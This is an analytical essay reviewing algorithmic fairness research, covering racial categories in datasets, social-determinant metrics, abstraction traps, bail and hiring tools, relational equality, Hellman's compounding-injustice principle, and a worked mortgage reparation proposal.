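Benthall and Haynes argue that systems that ignore race will reproduce racial inequality, but systems that use it reinforce categories that are unequal by definition. They propose having an algorithm derive race-like groups from patterns such as residential segregation. Hanna and colleagues reply that race continues to affect people's lives whatever a dataset calls it, and that a measure based on housing may not suit courts or schools. They would keep the racial categories and explain how officials or researchers assigned them. Careful developers could do this and still use the fairness metrics.

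*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, 2023) reviews 60 papers on race from the main algorithmic fairness conference between 2018 and 2020. The papers used 14 different racial classification schemes, and the most common, used in 11 papers, divided everyone into Black and white. Only about a fifth of the papers gave any reason for their choice, and some of the reasons were technical, such as the limits of an algorithm. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) provides a form on which developers can record which categories they chose and how they assigned people to them.

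Better records usually require collecting more data about people, and *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes the risks. Organisations can use the data for new purposes. For example, the US government built a tool in 2019 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, then in March 2020 told the Bureau of Prisons to use it in deciding whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Data sharing can also harm a whole group. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to disclose their HIV status after learning that the app had shared it with analytics firms. Companies that prefer not to ask people their race often guess it from surname and address, but the usual method can return only six census categories, which hides differences within each category.

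Collecting no demographic data has drawbacks too. Early in the pandemic, many state and local records of COVID-19 cases left out race, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Upturn's *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) describes a similar disagreement over whether companies should guess people's race. Some advocates want them to do so to find discrimination, while sceptics fear that it will encourage small adjustments to algorithms where larger changes are needed.

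### Measuring places instead of people

Hanna and colleagues recommend studying the processes that produce racial inequality as well as racial categories. Kasirzadeh co-wrote a position paper with a related proposal, *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026), published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Social determinants are features of places, institutions and policies that shape the chances of everyone they affect. School funding per pupil in a district is one, and a government can change it to improve the schools. A person's race is not a social determinant, and neither is a zip code, which is only an administrative label.

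Tang and colleagues use a formal model to argue that corrections based only on race can add to structural injustice. The model has a selective college, a rich region, and a poor region where applicants are less well prepared. An underrepresented minority lives disproportionately in the poor region, but within each region race makes no difference to preparation. The college reserves places for the minority.

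Suppose a college has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to the minority. The minority's proportional share is 20 places, but the college reserves 36, so it admits 18% of minority applicants and 8% of the others. If it applies those rates separately in each region, a minority applicant from the rich region must be in the top 18% of minority applicants there, and a majority applicant from the poor region must be in the top 8% of majority applicants there.

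If 18% of the rich region's applicants reach a given score but only 6% of the poor region's do, a majority applicant from the poor region can get in with a lower score. If the poor region's schools improve until 12% reach it, the same applicant needs a higher score than a minority applicant who went to better schools. The quota therefore creates a new burden as the gap between the regions narrows, which Tang and colleagues call a paradox.

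In general, the burden is certain unless there is some score s for which:

(share of rich region reaching s) / (share of poor region reaching s) ≥ η / (1 + (1 − η) × m/M)

Here η is the number of reserved places divided by the proportional share (36/20 = 1.8), m is the number of minority applicants, and M is the number of other applicants. The right-hand side is the ratio of the two admission rates (18/8, or 2.25, in the example), and it grows with the quota.

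The paradox depends on the separate regional cutoffs. If the college ranked each group across both regions, majority applicants would face the higher cutoff however wide the gap was. The simpler complaint, that a majority applicant from a bad school gets no help and competes for fewer places, applies either way. But the model covers only a fixed quota, and where the law allows it, a college could weigh both race and region instead. The US Supreme Court barred racial quotas in university admissions in 1978 and race-conscious admissions generally in 2023, so American colleges can no longer do either. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out discrimination within a region, such as bias inside a single school. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably object to separating race from neighbourhood at all.

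The paper's data show how much people of the same race and sex can differ. In California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived, partly because the deprivation index takes income into account. Records from an American hospital network are more informative. White women in poor areas had their first breast screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in rich areas, although the network used the same guideline everywhere. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in the poor region, giving women there the rich region's pattern of first screenings raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461. Tang and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause of the delay.

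One proposed metric, Social Determinant Parity, compares a system's results across areas with different levels of deprivation. It applies the independence criterion to place instead of race, so it has the same problem that equal rates can be wrong where needs differ. It can also miss ordinary discrimination. In a city where Black and white applicants lived in the same areas, an employer who turned away only the Black applicants could satisfy it.

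## Fairness as a property of institutions and social relations

Researchers who compare places instead of people are still testing the results of one system. Some critics think such tests can't measure fairness, because fairness is a property of the courts, employers and colleges that use the system. On this view, a risk score by itself is neither fair nor unfair, just as a thermometer reading by itself is neither good nor bad medical care.

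### Five abstraction traps

Programmers cope with complexity by abstraction. They describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit misleads researchers when the component is supposed to be fair. They describe five traps:

- **Framing:** modelling only part of the system that has to be fair. A vendor may guarantee a court that racial disparity will stay below some level if it uses the recommended thresholds. But judges follow recommendations only some of the time, and if they depart from them more often for one group, the guarantee may be worthless.
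- **Portability:** moving a tool to a setting it doesn't suit. Light bulbs and generators that engineers developed in France failed in West Africa, where the engineers had not considered how villagers would share electricity and pay for it. Code that carries the label "fair" in hiring may fail in a courtroom for similar reasons.
- **Formalism:** reducing fairness to a formula. In American employment law, the four-fifths rule only opens the argument. The employer can answer that its test is job-related and necessary, and the applicant can answer that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. A metric that checks the ratio leaves out the rest of the procedure.
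- **Ripple effects:** overlooking how people react to the tool. The COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants have an obvious reason to lie, and a model that assumes honest answers will then misjudge them.
- **Solutionism:** assuming that the remedy must involve technology. A court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release those charged with nonviolent crimes by default, with no score at all.

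Selbst and colleagues advise developers to work through the list backwards, asking whether to build anything before asking how. They concede that modelling everything around a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction, and they recommend including at least one social element, such as an institution or a likely human response. This advice is practical, but it doesn't specify how much context is enough, so a team could model the judges carefully and still leave out the police.

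### Is it a category error to call an algorithm fair?

The same paper calls it a "category error" to speak of a tool's fairness apart from its social setting, because a tool isn't fair or unfair on its own. To develop this point, Narayanan asks whether it would be just for courts to use the COMPAS score if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. Some legal theorists object to jailing anyone for what they might do, because it treats people as dangers to contain rather than as agents responsible for their choices. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge the score. As Green and Hu also objected, comparing groups cannot reveal a wrong that the court does to everyone. Narayanan takes no side on preventive detention, and complains only that the argument about disparity drew attention away from it.

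In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure how much detention harms the person detained. They read American constitutional law as allowing pretrial detention only if it prevents more harm than it inflicts, with the detainee's suffering counted in full. Their survey asked people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a particular crime. The median respondent equated one day in jail with a burglary, three days with a robbery and a month with an aggravated assault. The answers varied little by race, gender or class, or by whether respondents had been in jail or been victims of crime.

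On those figures, a month's detention is justified only if it can be expected to prevent as much harm as an aggravated assault causes. In one validation study of COMPAS, 2.5% of the highest-risk defendants were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would therefore have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Some offences never lead to an arrest, but even if only one violent offence in four did, the court would still have to jail ten people to prevent one offence.

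Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who are worth detaining. Their calculation leaves out the costs to everyone except the detainee and the victim, and the risk that a defendant will flee. They admit that it can seem unjust to give a defendant's welfare the same weight as that of someone the defendant has been credibly accused of threatening. But the calculation does not use race, so it would count against detaining people based on COMPAS scores even if the scores' errors fell equally on every group.

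Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. Some products score video interviews, and others time how long an applicant waits before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists tested Retorio, a video tool, they got much higher scores for the same video after digitally adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. A program that scored applicants at random would select every group at the same rate and have the same error rates in each, so it would satisfy both independence and separation.

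Narayanan thinks such hiring tools harm applicants even when there is no disparity, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will score well. Employers use the tools mainly for low-paid jobs, such as those in retail and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. An auditor who examines only one product cannot see that pattern.

These cases show that a practice can pass a fairness metric and still be unjust. The claim that calling an algorithm fair or unfair is a category error is stronger, and probably too strong. People sensibly call rules unfair, and an algorithm is a kind of rule. A bail score that added ten points for being Black would be unfair whichever court used it. A more defensible claim is that a model's fairness often depends on facts outside the model.

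Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, give a mathematical example in which a firm offers a job candidate a wage w. If she accepts, her payoff is w − 1 and the firm's is 2 − w, so she breaks even at a wage of 1, and a wage of 1.5 splits the gain equally. If she refuses, each takes what the rest of the market offers. Suppose other employers would pay her 1.5, but she and the firm both believe the figure is only 0.5. The firm offers 0.5, she accepts, and her payoff is −0.5. Neither discovers the mistake, because she never tries another employer. A candidate who knows that other employers would pay 1.5 refuses the same offer, takes a job elsewhere at that wage and ends with a payoff of 0.5.

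The firm applied the same decision rule both times, so no metric calculated from the rule alone can distinguish the two cases. A firm that offered everyone 0.5 would also satisfy independence, separation and counterfactual fairness, even if every candidate accepted and was worse off as a result. Fish and Stark present the first candidate's position as one of unequal standing. But a guaranteed minimum wage above 1 would protect her too, and they acknowledge that a standard based on people's welfare could rule out the bad result. The example is better evidence that fairness depends on the surrounding market than that it consists in social relations.

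### Studying algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning whole organisations, including policymakers, the software, the officials who apply it and the people whose cases they decide. Officials in a traditional bureaucracy usually work out their goals while choosing between policies, and never write the goals down, but a predictive model needs an explicit goal at the start. If nobody with the authority to set one does so, the technical staff may pick whatever is easiest to program. According to Narayanan, the move to algorithms in organ transplantation prioritised maximising the overall benefit from transplants over other moral considerations, with little public debate.

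Officials' use of a risk score can matter more than the score itself. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Megan Stevenson traced the difference to geography. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties, while Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. An audit of the score alone would not have revealed this. Green cites Stevenson's study and another in saying that judges responded to risk scores in racially biased ways, but Stevenson's comparison within counties doesn't support that reading.

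A wider study can also cover options that a metric leaves out. If a welfare office treats its number of places as fixed, it can only decide who should get them. It could instead spend less on prediction and more on places, and Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that this does more good under certain conditions.

The wider view can also favour an algorithm, because it takes into account what the algorithm would replace. In a 2018 simulation that Narayanan cites, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using predictions in bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while reducing racial disparities. Anyone who thinks a month in jail is as bad as an assault has a strong reason to want that reduction in jailing.

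A simulation assumes that courts act on the predictions, and Kentucky's experience gives reason to doubt that they do. But giving judges more discretion is not clearly better. In another study, only 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm's predictions when they overrode it, apparently because those judges had information the algorithm lacked. Some overrides have nothing to do with prediction, as when a judge thinks a young defendant is less culpable. A fair evaluation would therefore compare complete arrangements: judges alone, judges with a score, and release by default.

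The metrics still have a use. The textbook that Narayanan co-wrote treats them as "at best diagnostics", so that unequal error rates are a reason to investigate an institution rather than to constrain the model. Obermeyer and colleagues used calibration this way when they compared patients' scores with their health. Regulators may still want a fixed test, because an agency responsible for thousands of products cannot spend a year inside every organisation that buys one, and a crude check may be better than none.

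### Why a perfect score would still jail more Black defendants

Green considers the best possible bail score, one that never makes a mistake. It would satisfy both separation and sufficiency, since perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the impossibility result. At Broward County's base rates, judges who detained everyone flagged by a perfect predictor of rearrest would have jailed 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants.

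Green holds that better labels would not remove the whole gap, because past and present discrimination has created conditions that put Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, in addition to any bias in arrests. A court that followed the perfect score would therefore still punish people for those conditions, as Green and Hu had objected, even though its decisions looked fair.

Green grants that a perfect score would help low-risk Black defendants whom a judge might otherwise stereotype as dangerous. A defender of the score could add that the people it protects from crime often live in the same neighbourhoods as the people jailed because of it. Green answers that the defender assumes a court can only jail people or release them.

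Green calls the alternative substantive algorithmic fairness. For any decision, Green first asks whether disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision and its consequences make that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, Green accepts the ordinary metrics as appropriate. Otherwise, reformers should look at what happens before and after the decision. The relational response is to reduce the disparities that feed into the decision, and the structural response is to reduce how much depends on it.

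### College admissions and bail

Debates about American college admissions are usually about whether to judge every applicant by one standard or give disadvantaged applicants special treatment. The relational response is to distribute school resources more equally, so that Black applicants no longer arrive with lower average grades, and to recognise kinds of achievement beyond those that dominant groups usually promote. The structural response is to create more routes to a comfortable life without a degree, so that rejection does less harm. Green takes the structural response from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who argues that fights over equal opportunity are so bitter because so much depends on a few contests.

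Applicants can claim a right to be judged by the same standard as everyone else. A student with top marks may reasonably ask why the college preferred someone with lower ones, and an answer about national patterns of school funding will not satisfy her. Green's two responses fit this claim better than one might expect, because they change the conditions around the decision and can leave the standard alone. This is also their main weakness, because better primary schools will help applicants fifteen years from now, but the college has to choose a class this spring. Neither response settles whether it should take an applicant's school into account in the meantime.

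For bail, the relational response includes spending on education, welfare and affordable housing. Green cites research linking all three to lower crime. It also includes repealing criminal laws that legislators have used to subjugate minorities. The structural response is to jail fewer people whatever their risk, give high-risk defendants social and material support, and limit the damage that detention does to defendants' trials and job prospects. Algorithms have a smaller part in these plans. Several states use them to clear old criminal records faster, and a court could use a risk score to decide whom to help.

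The evidence that courts could do this safely is encouraging but incomplete. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending, though other things may have changed at the same time. Green also cites a study which found that detention prevents some crime in the short term but causes crime later, with no net effect. That weakens the public-safety case for jail, but a released defendant may still attack someone before trial.

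### In what sense this escapes the impossibility result

The theorem remains true, and the two responses get around it differently. Take the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 20%, and let the outcome be rearrest. A score with a true positive rate and a positive predictive value of 80% in both groups had false positive rates of 20% and 5%. The gap shrinks as the first group's base rate falls:

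| First group's base rate | Its false positive rate | Second group's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 30% | 8.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% |

If better schools and housing lowered the first group's base rate to 30%, its false positive rate would fall to 8.6%. At 20% the conflict would disappear, because equal base rates are the theorem's other exception. The relational response moves a society towards that exception, and it reduces the conflict even if it only narrows the gap in base rates.

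The structural response does not change the base rates, so the error rates remain unequal. Among 100 people in each group who would not be rearrested, the score wrongly flags 20 in the first and 5 in the second. If a flag means thirty days in jail, the first group serves 600 undeserved days and the second 150. If it means free transport to court, nobody loses any liberty, and the errors that matter are the missed cases, because those people go without help. If help runs short, the court must again decide which errors to equalise, though with much less at stake.

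Green is right that nobody can satisfy every definition of fairness "when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society". A legislature or court system that can change the inequality or the consequences of the decision can escape this limit, but it still binds a judge who has to rule now and whose only available response to risk is jail.

### What developers can be expected to do

A company that makes bail software cannot fund schools or repeal criminal laws. Critics can say that if fairness requires these things, no developer will ever produce a fair system, and the definition will not distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Green addresses policymakers and campaigners as well as computer scientists, and wants computer scientists to consider not building a system at all. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, likewise says that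 engineers should not be solely responsible for fairness.

The objection is much weaker if judging an institution is kept separate from assigning duties within it. A city's water can be unsafe even though the company that made the pumps did nothing wrong. Similarly, a bail system can be unfair even though the software vendor did its job well. The vendor can be expected to report error rates by group, to state which conclusions the score does not support, and to stop advertising it as a way to make courts fair. The court decides whether to use the score, and the legislature decides whether risk is a ground for jail.

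This reply would not satisfy anyone who wants a single new definition, because "fair" would have a narrow meaning for products, which the metrics partly capture, and a wide one for institutions. The division also gives each party an excuse to blame the others. That is a reason for the developer's duties to still include asking whether to build the tool at all, which is the question raised by the solutionism trap.

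Another complaint is that the wide definition has no threshold, so an auditor cannot tell when an institution has failed. Green admits that the method is not a precise roadmap but counts this as a strength, because the reforms that can succeed differ from place to place. Following the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, Green suggests listing desirable reforms, keeping those that would work, and then pursuing those that could win support. These steps may help a campaigner choose between reforms, but they still don't give an auditor a threshold. Green also expects defenders of the usual metrics to answer no to both opening questions, even about bail.

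The metrics have a version of the same problem, since no theorem shows that a four-fifths rule is better than a nine-tenths rule, and Narayanan would let democratic politics decide how much disparity is acceptable. A wider view can still allow numerical thresholds. Stevenson and Mayson derived one from the purpose of detention and people's own valuations, but it applies to whether a court should detain someone, not to how much inequality the court may tolerate.

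### Relational equality

Green's approach draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. In a 1999 essay on the point of equality, Anderson mainly criticized luck egalitarianism, the view that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for bad choices. She objected that such a society would abandon those it considered imprudent and insult those it helped. She imagined a state board writing to disabled citizens that it was sending them money because their lives were less worth living than other people's. Anderson held that the aim of equality is a community whose members stand as equals, and that the distribution of goods matters largely because it affects whether they do.

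In later work Anderson distinguished three kinds of hierarchy, which Kong applies to machine learning. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes portray some groups as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give some people's interests more weight than others'. In a hierarchy of domination, some people are subject to the arbitrary and unaccountable power of others. A defendant held in jail because of a score that nobody will explain and she cannot contest can object to being dominated, even if the score is correct.

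Kong argues that most fairness research relies on distributive equality alone. Researchers ask whether groups receive equal shares of opportunities, or of burdens such as errors. Kong thinks this approach accounts well for lost jobs and income but not for harms to a group's standing. For example, a group of LGBTQ video creators sued YouTube, alleging that its algorithms had flagged safe videos as adult content because they contained words like "gay" or "transgender". Repaying the lost advertising income would address the distributive harm, but it would not withdraw the suggestion that the creators' lives are indecent.

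Kong gives two replies to the objection that respect is another good, which society could distribute equally. The first, from Anderson, is that esteem and standing exist between people, so nobody can divide them up and hand them out. This is not decisive, because the value of a vote also depends on how many votes other people have, yet it makes sense to demand that everyone get one. The second reply is that the only reason to want respect shared equally is that people are already moral equals, which is the relational principle. This is more persuasive because it explains why it would be wrong for software to insult every group to the same degree, even though giving nobody any respect would distribute it equally.

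Unlike some relational egalitarians, Kong keeps distributive equality as a second and equally basic principle. Kong worries that a purely relational theory would lead people to neglect material losses, just as Marxists once neglected racism and sexism by treating them as by-products of class. This is a reasonable prediction about how people would use the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

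Kong's framework has more trouble with unfairness outside any social hierarchy. Suppose an insurer wrongly predicts that drivers of red cars will have more costly accidents. Kong considers this mainly an economic mistake, because it is unrelated to structural inequality. But a careful driver who pays more because of her car's colour could reasonably say that the insurer has treated her unfairly, even though nobody looks down on owners of red cars. She is asking to be judged on relevant grounds, like anyone else, and formal equality explains that claim better than relational equality does.

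### Two tools for disabled people

Fairness metrics are hard to apply to disability because disabilities vary so much and many people choose not to disclose them. A developer may therefore be unable to form the groups whose error rates the metrics compare. Bennett and Keyes (2019) argue in *What is the Point of Fairness?* that even a developer with good data would miss much of what matters.

Bennett and Keyes give the example of software that diagnoses autism from children's facial expressions and movements. Researchers train it on children already diagnosed, and existing diagnostic practice is more likely to overlook girls and children from ethnic minorities. Bennett and Keyes object to the usual remedy of more varied data because it would strengthen psychiatrists' power to decide who counts as autistic and leave patients with even less say. It also assumes that an early diagnosis is good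 for the child, when the label can lead to harmful therapies meant to change behaviour.

They raise these doubts without figures on how often early diagnosis does harm, and the narrower concern still matters. Where schools or insurers help only diagnosed children, a girl whom the software misses goes without that help, and unequal error rates would signal this problem. Green's structural response fits the case well. If schools gave support according to need, without waiting for a diagnosis, families would have less to lose from the software's mistakes and the psychiatrist's authority.

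The other example is software that describes the surroundings to blind people. Such systems often fail to recognise household objects from poorer or non-Western homes, which better data could correct. Bennett and Keyes also object that the software moves judgement from the user to a commercial product, whereas a white cane leaves it with the person holding the cane. They add that the software treats sight as the superior sense, while research on touch and hearing gets less attention, and that it makes surveillance technology easier to defend.

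Relational equality supports part of this criticism, since a user who cannot check or overrule the description depends on the company that supplies it. But under relational equality, what blind people want also matters. Some may value the independence the software gives them and resent being told that it reinforces a hierarchy of the senses. A developer who took their equal standing seriously would ask them before deciding whether to improve the tool, redesign it or not build it at all.

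## Past injustice: the duty not to compound it and the duty to repair it

Relational equality concerns how people stand towards one another now, but other arguments for redefining fairness start from past injustice. Such injustice can lower the scores a model gives people even when its data are correct. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) asks whether this should matter to someone who uses the scores but had no part in the injustice.

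### Hellman's argument

People have a duty to help build just institutions, and they may owe compensation for wrongs they committed. Hellman proposes a further duty, which limits how anyone may treat a victim of injustice in the present. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Injustice often leaves its victims with traits that really do predict bad outcomes, such as low income or poor health.
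2. Someone who takes an injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for disadvantaging the victim, and so makes the harm worse, compounds the injustice.
3. If an action would compound an injustice, that is a moral reason against it, even for someone who had no part in the original wrong.
4. There is therefore a moral reason against using accurate predictions to disadvantage victims of injustice, and greater accuracy will not remove it.

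Other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound injustice. Hellman thinks a woman may leave an abusive partner even if he is abusive because he was abused himself. In hiring, the principle may matter only in close cases, by favouring an applicant whose poor schooling left her slightly less skilled than a rival.

Switching to different data may not solve the problem. Hellman imagines a man called Darnell, whose pay is low because employers have discriminated against him for being Black. A mortgage lender realises that relying on income will exclude many Black applicants, so it uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But discrimination may have affected all three. A program that searches for new predictors will often find other effects of the same injustice, unless its developers design it to look for predictors that reduce the disparity.

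### The insurer and the abused woman

Hellman's main example is life insurance. Amy's partner has abused her, so she is more likely than other women to die in the coming year. Leaving him may not reduce that risk, because women who leave are at especially high risk of being killed. An insurer that sets prices by risk will charge her more. The abuse is its reason for charging more, and the higher price adds a financial loss to what she has already suffered. Hellman concludes that the insurer should charge her the ordinary rate.

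In an invented example, an insurer has 10,000 customers, 200 of whom are victims of abuse, and it expects yearly claims of $200 for an ordinary customer and $600 for a victim. Charging everyone $208 would cover the total of $2,080,000. Each victim would save $392, and everyone else would pay $8 more. But a rival could charge ordinary customers $200 and turn victims away, leaving the first insurer with the victims, who pay $208 each and cost $600. Hellman therefore thinks a law that binds every insurer may be necessary, and cites a count of 42 American states that prohibit at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

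Most people would probably agree with Hellman about Amy, but perhaps for other reasons. Amy is badly off through no fault of her own, as she would be if her risk came from an inherited heart condition. Hellman does not rule out a similar duty not to compound misfortune. If that duty is just as strong, the fact that someone wronged Amy does not strengthen her complaint about the price.

### Eidelson's two complaints

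*Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) distinguishes two complaints about accurate prediction. One is that it sustains patterned inequality, in which members of a visible group, such as Black Americans, are overrepresented among the worse off. The other, made by Hellman, is that it wrongs the particular person it disadvantages.

Eidelson accepts the complaint about patterns. When race correlates with skills, employers use race to predict skills. People who expect to be judged this way have less reason to acquire the skills, so the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. Segregation then concentrates the losses among people who depend on one another for jobs and contacts, and stigma makes the rest of society more willing to accept the result. These effects make it harder for people to live as equals. The harm would occur even if employers could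 identify the best candidates without error, and even if the pattern had arisen innocently. Because this complaint is about consequences, Eidelson accepts that it can be a reason not to loosen lending criteria if many of the new borrowers would default.

Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong, and thinks two other concerns explain the reaction to Amy's case. People should hesitate to burden anyone who is already badly off, whatever the cause, and an insurer that treats abuse as just another pricing variable may seem to accept the abuse. Eidelson offers an example meant to exclude the second concern. A state denies early release to prisoners whose personality test shows a tendency to violence, and one prisoner has that tendency because he was abused as a child. The trait would be just as relevant in a world without child abuse. In Eidelson's view, the state owes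 this prisoner what it owes any other prisoner who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

Hellman can answer that the state is still using an effect of the abuse against the prisoner. But Hellman also holds that opening a shop beside a recently robbed competitor compounds the robbery only if the robbery is a reason for opening there. Eidelson asks why the prisoner's case is different, since the abuse plays no part in the state's reasons. In a published reply, Hellman maintained that there is a distinct wrong and suggested that Eidelson and Hellman may simply have different intuitions.

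Eidelson's objection is strong against the widest version of the principle, because employers and lenders would care about skills and savings in any society. Hellman's complaint is more persuasive when the decision-maker committed the original wrong. If a state underfunded a girl's school and later refused her a job for lacking skills the school never taught her, she could reasonably say the state owed her more than it owed other unskilled applicants.

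The two complaints also cover different people. An unnecessary height requirement for prison guards sustains a pattern by keeping women out of a mostly male job, but it doesn't compound a past injustice, because no past injustice made women shorter. A wealthy recent immigrant from Africa may have suffered little racial injustice, so rejecting him would compound little or none, though it could still reinforce a racial pattern.

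### Evidence that depends on injustice

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) focus on whether evidence would be informative at all without injustice. They compare two systems that tell police where to go. One forecasts where crime will happen from past crime records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it scans nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. Both systems send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops and more risk of police violence. Loi and colleagues still think the forecasting system is less fair.

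They argue that existing theories can't explain the difference. Both systems produce unequal error rates, and the forecasts would still seem worse if the police adjusted them to equalise the false alarm rates. Race influences the output of both, so both violate counterfactual fairness. Hellman's principle also applies to both, because each adds to the burdens of neighbourhoods that segregation and underinvestment have already harmed. Prediction itself isn't the problem either, since few people object to posting officers at a busy station because pickpockets work there.

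The criticism of Hellman overlooks that, on her account, compounding an injustice is a reason against acting that other reasons can outweigh. A victim who needs help now is a much stronger reason to send officers than a forecast is, which could explain the difference between the two cases without a new principle.

Loi and colleagues propose a test with four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
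2. Ask whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar society without the injustice, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. If not, it fails.

Camera footage of an attacker does not depend on past injustice, because a camera would record the attacker in any society. Crime records do depend on it if crime clusters in a neighbourhood because of segregation and poverty, but not if it clusters around a station because of the crowds. When evidence depends on past injustice, officials should be extra cautious about using it to punish or restrict people, but they have an additional reason to use it to support them, for example with better street lighting.

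Loi and colleagues think the test escapes Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to "changing only race", because it removes an unjust practice and leaves race alone. Someone still has to judge what society would be like without that practice. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and that without segregation, for example, postcodes would probably not predict creditworthiness.

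The test works less well for a mortgage applicant's down payment. A borrower who has put little money into a house has less to lose by defaulting, and the lender may not recover the debt if prices fall. Neither fact depends on injustice, so a small down payment passes at the second step. Yet many Black Americans have small down payments because officials and lenders kept their parents and grandparents from building wealth through housing. The test covers only the link between down payment and default, not why the applicant has so little money. It would also seem to pass the evidence against Amy, because past abuse would signal danger even in a society with no structural injustice.

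Loi and colleagues accept a similar result in medicine. Poor access to healthy food and preventive care has made type 2 diabetes more common in some communities. If a scarce drug works less well in people with diabetes, the diagnosis passes the test. They agree that withholding the drug from these patients would compound an injustice, but find it easier to defend than withholding the drug from people who can't easily store it because their housing is unstable. In the housing case, a hospital could help with storage. The test therefore works better as an addition to Hellman's principle than as a replacement for it.

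A yes-or-no test also fits badly when an injustice strengthens evidence that would exist without it. Suppose a district's crime record raises the chance that a patrol will find a crime from 2% to 10%, but in a just society the record would raise that chance only to 4%. The record would still be informative, but most of its present value would come from the injustice. The four steps do not specify how much of its present value would have to remain without the injustice.

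### From fairness to repair

Both Hellman's principle and the test limit what people may do with evidence. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) go further and argue that developers should use algorithms to undo inequality. They criticise fairness research for "algorithmic idealism", the assumption that society rewards merit and that better data and mathematics will reveal who has it.

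Legal reparation normally requires an identifiable wrongdoer and victim, and a proven link between them. Davis and colleagues drop these requirements because they think oppression works through institutions, habits and language, often with no single culprit. They also draw on intersectionality, the view that disadvantages such as racism and sexism interact and cannot be understood separately.

Their examples are more radical than most proposals for fair algorithms. Under their proposal, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool would have raised the scores of women, transgender and non-binary applicants, and might have lowered scores for traits stereotypically associated with white men. A court's risk tool would require a higher risk score before classing a Black defendant as likely to reoffend. They would not use an algorithm that could not serve such ends.

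In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) develop the proposal into a book-length case for replacing fairness with repair and redress. The argument for replacing the word depends on a narrow definition, which Davis gives in the blog essay *Algorithmic reparation*: fairness means treating people the same in a neutral process. Critics such as Green use the word much more broadly, and could count repair as part of fairness. Davis also argues that fairness research is not working, because bias persists despite years of effort. That is a reason to try something else, but it doesn't establish that reparation would do better. Even supporters may not agree on what reparation requires, since philosophers dispute the definition of reparations, as Zhang (2023) points out in *Redress and worldmaking*.

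### A proposal for mortgages

*Beyond Fairness* (So, Lohia and colleagues, 2022) works out what reparation might cost in American mortgage lending. It begins with 1930s maps on which a federal agency graded neighbourhoods by lending risk. Places where Black people and immigrants lived typically received the lowest grade, and redlining, the refusal to insure mortgages there, kept many residents from buying homes. From 1940 to 2016, homes in the lowest-graded areas remained cheaper than those in better-graded areas nearby. The maps may partly record decline already under way, and the paper treats them as a sign of how officials and lenders saw a neighbourhood, not as proof of what caused its later prices.

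Under the proposal, the recipients are Black applicants whom lenders would refuse a prime loan, meaning one at close to the best market rate. Governments pay, and each applicant receives enough to qualify. To calculate the amounts, the team trained a model on 2020 mortgage records, without race or sex, to predict who gets a prime loan. For each Black applicant the model rejected, they then looked for a larger down payment or a reduction in monthly debt payments that would reverse the decision. If L is the loan, V the value of the home and t the highest acceptable ratio of loan to value, the down-payment help needed is:

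L − t × V

Someone who wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 home, when the limit is 80%, needs $5,000.

The team ran separate calculations for conventional loans, which typically require a 20% down payment, and for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which require as little as 3.5%.

| | Conventional loans | FHA loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants refused a prime loan by the model | 41,830 | 52,973 |
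| Could qualify with help | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Total down-payment help | $891 million | none |
| Total help with debts, per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |
| Average down-payment help | $41,256 | none |
| Average help with debts, per month | $205 | $578 |

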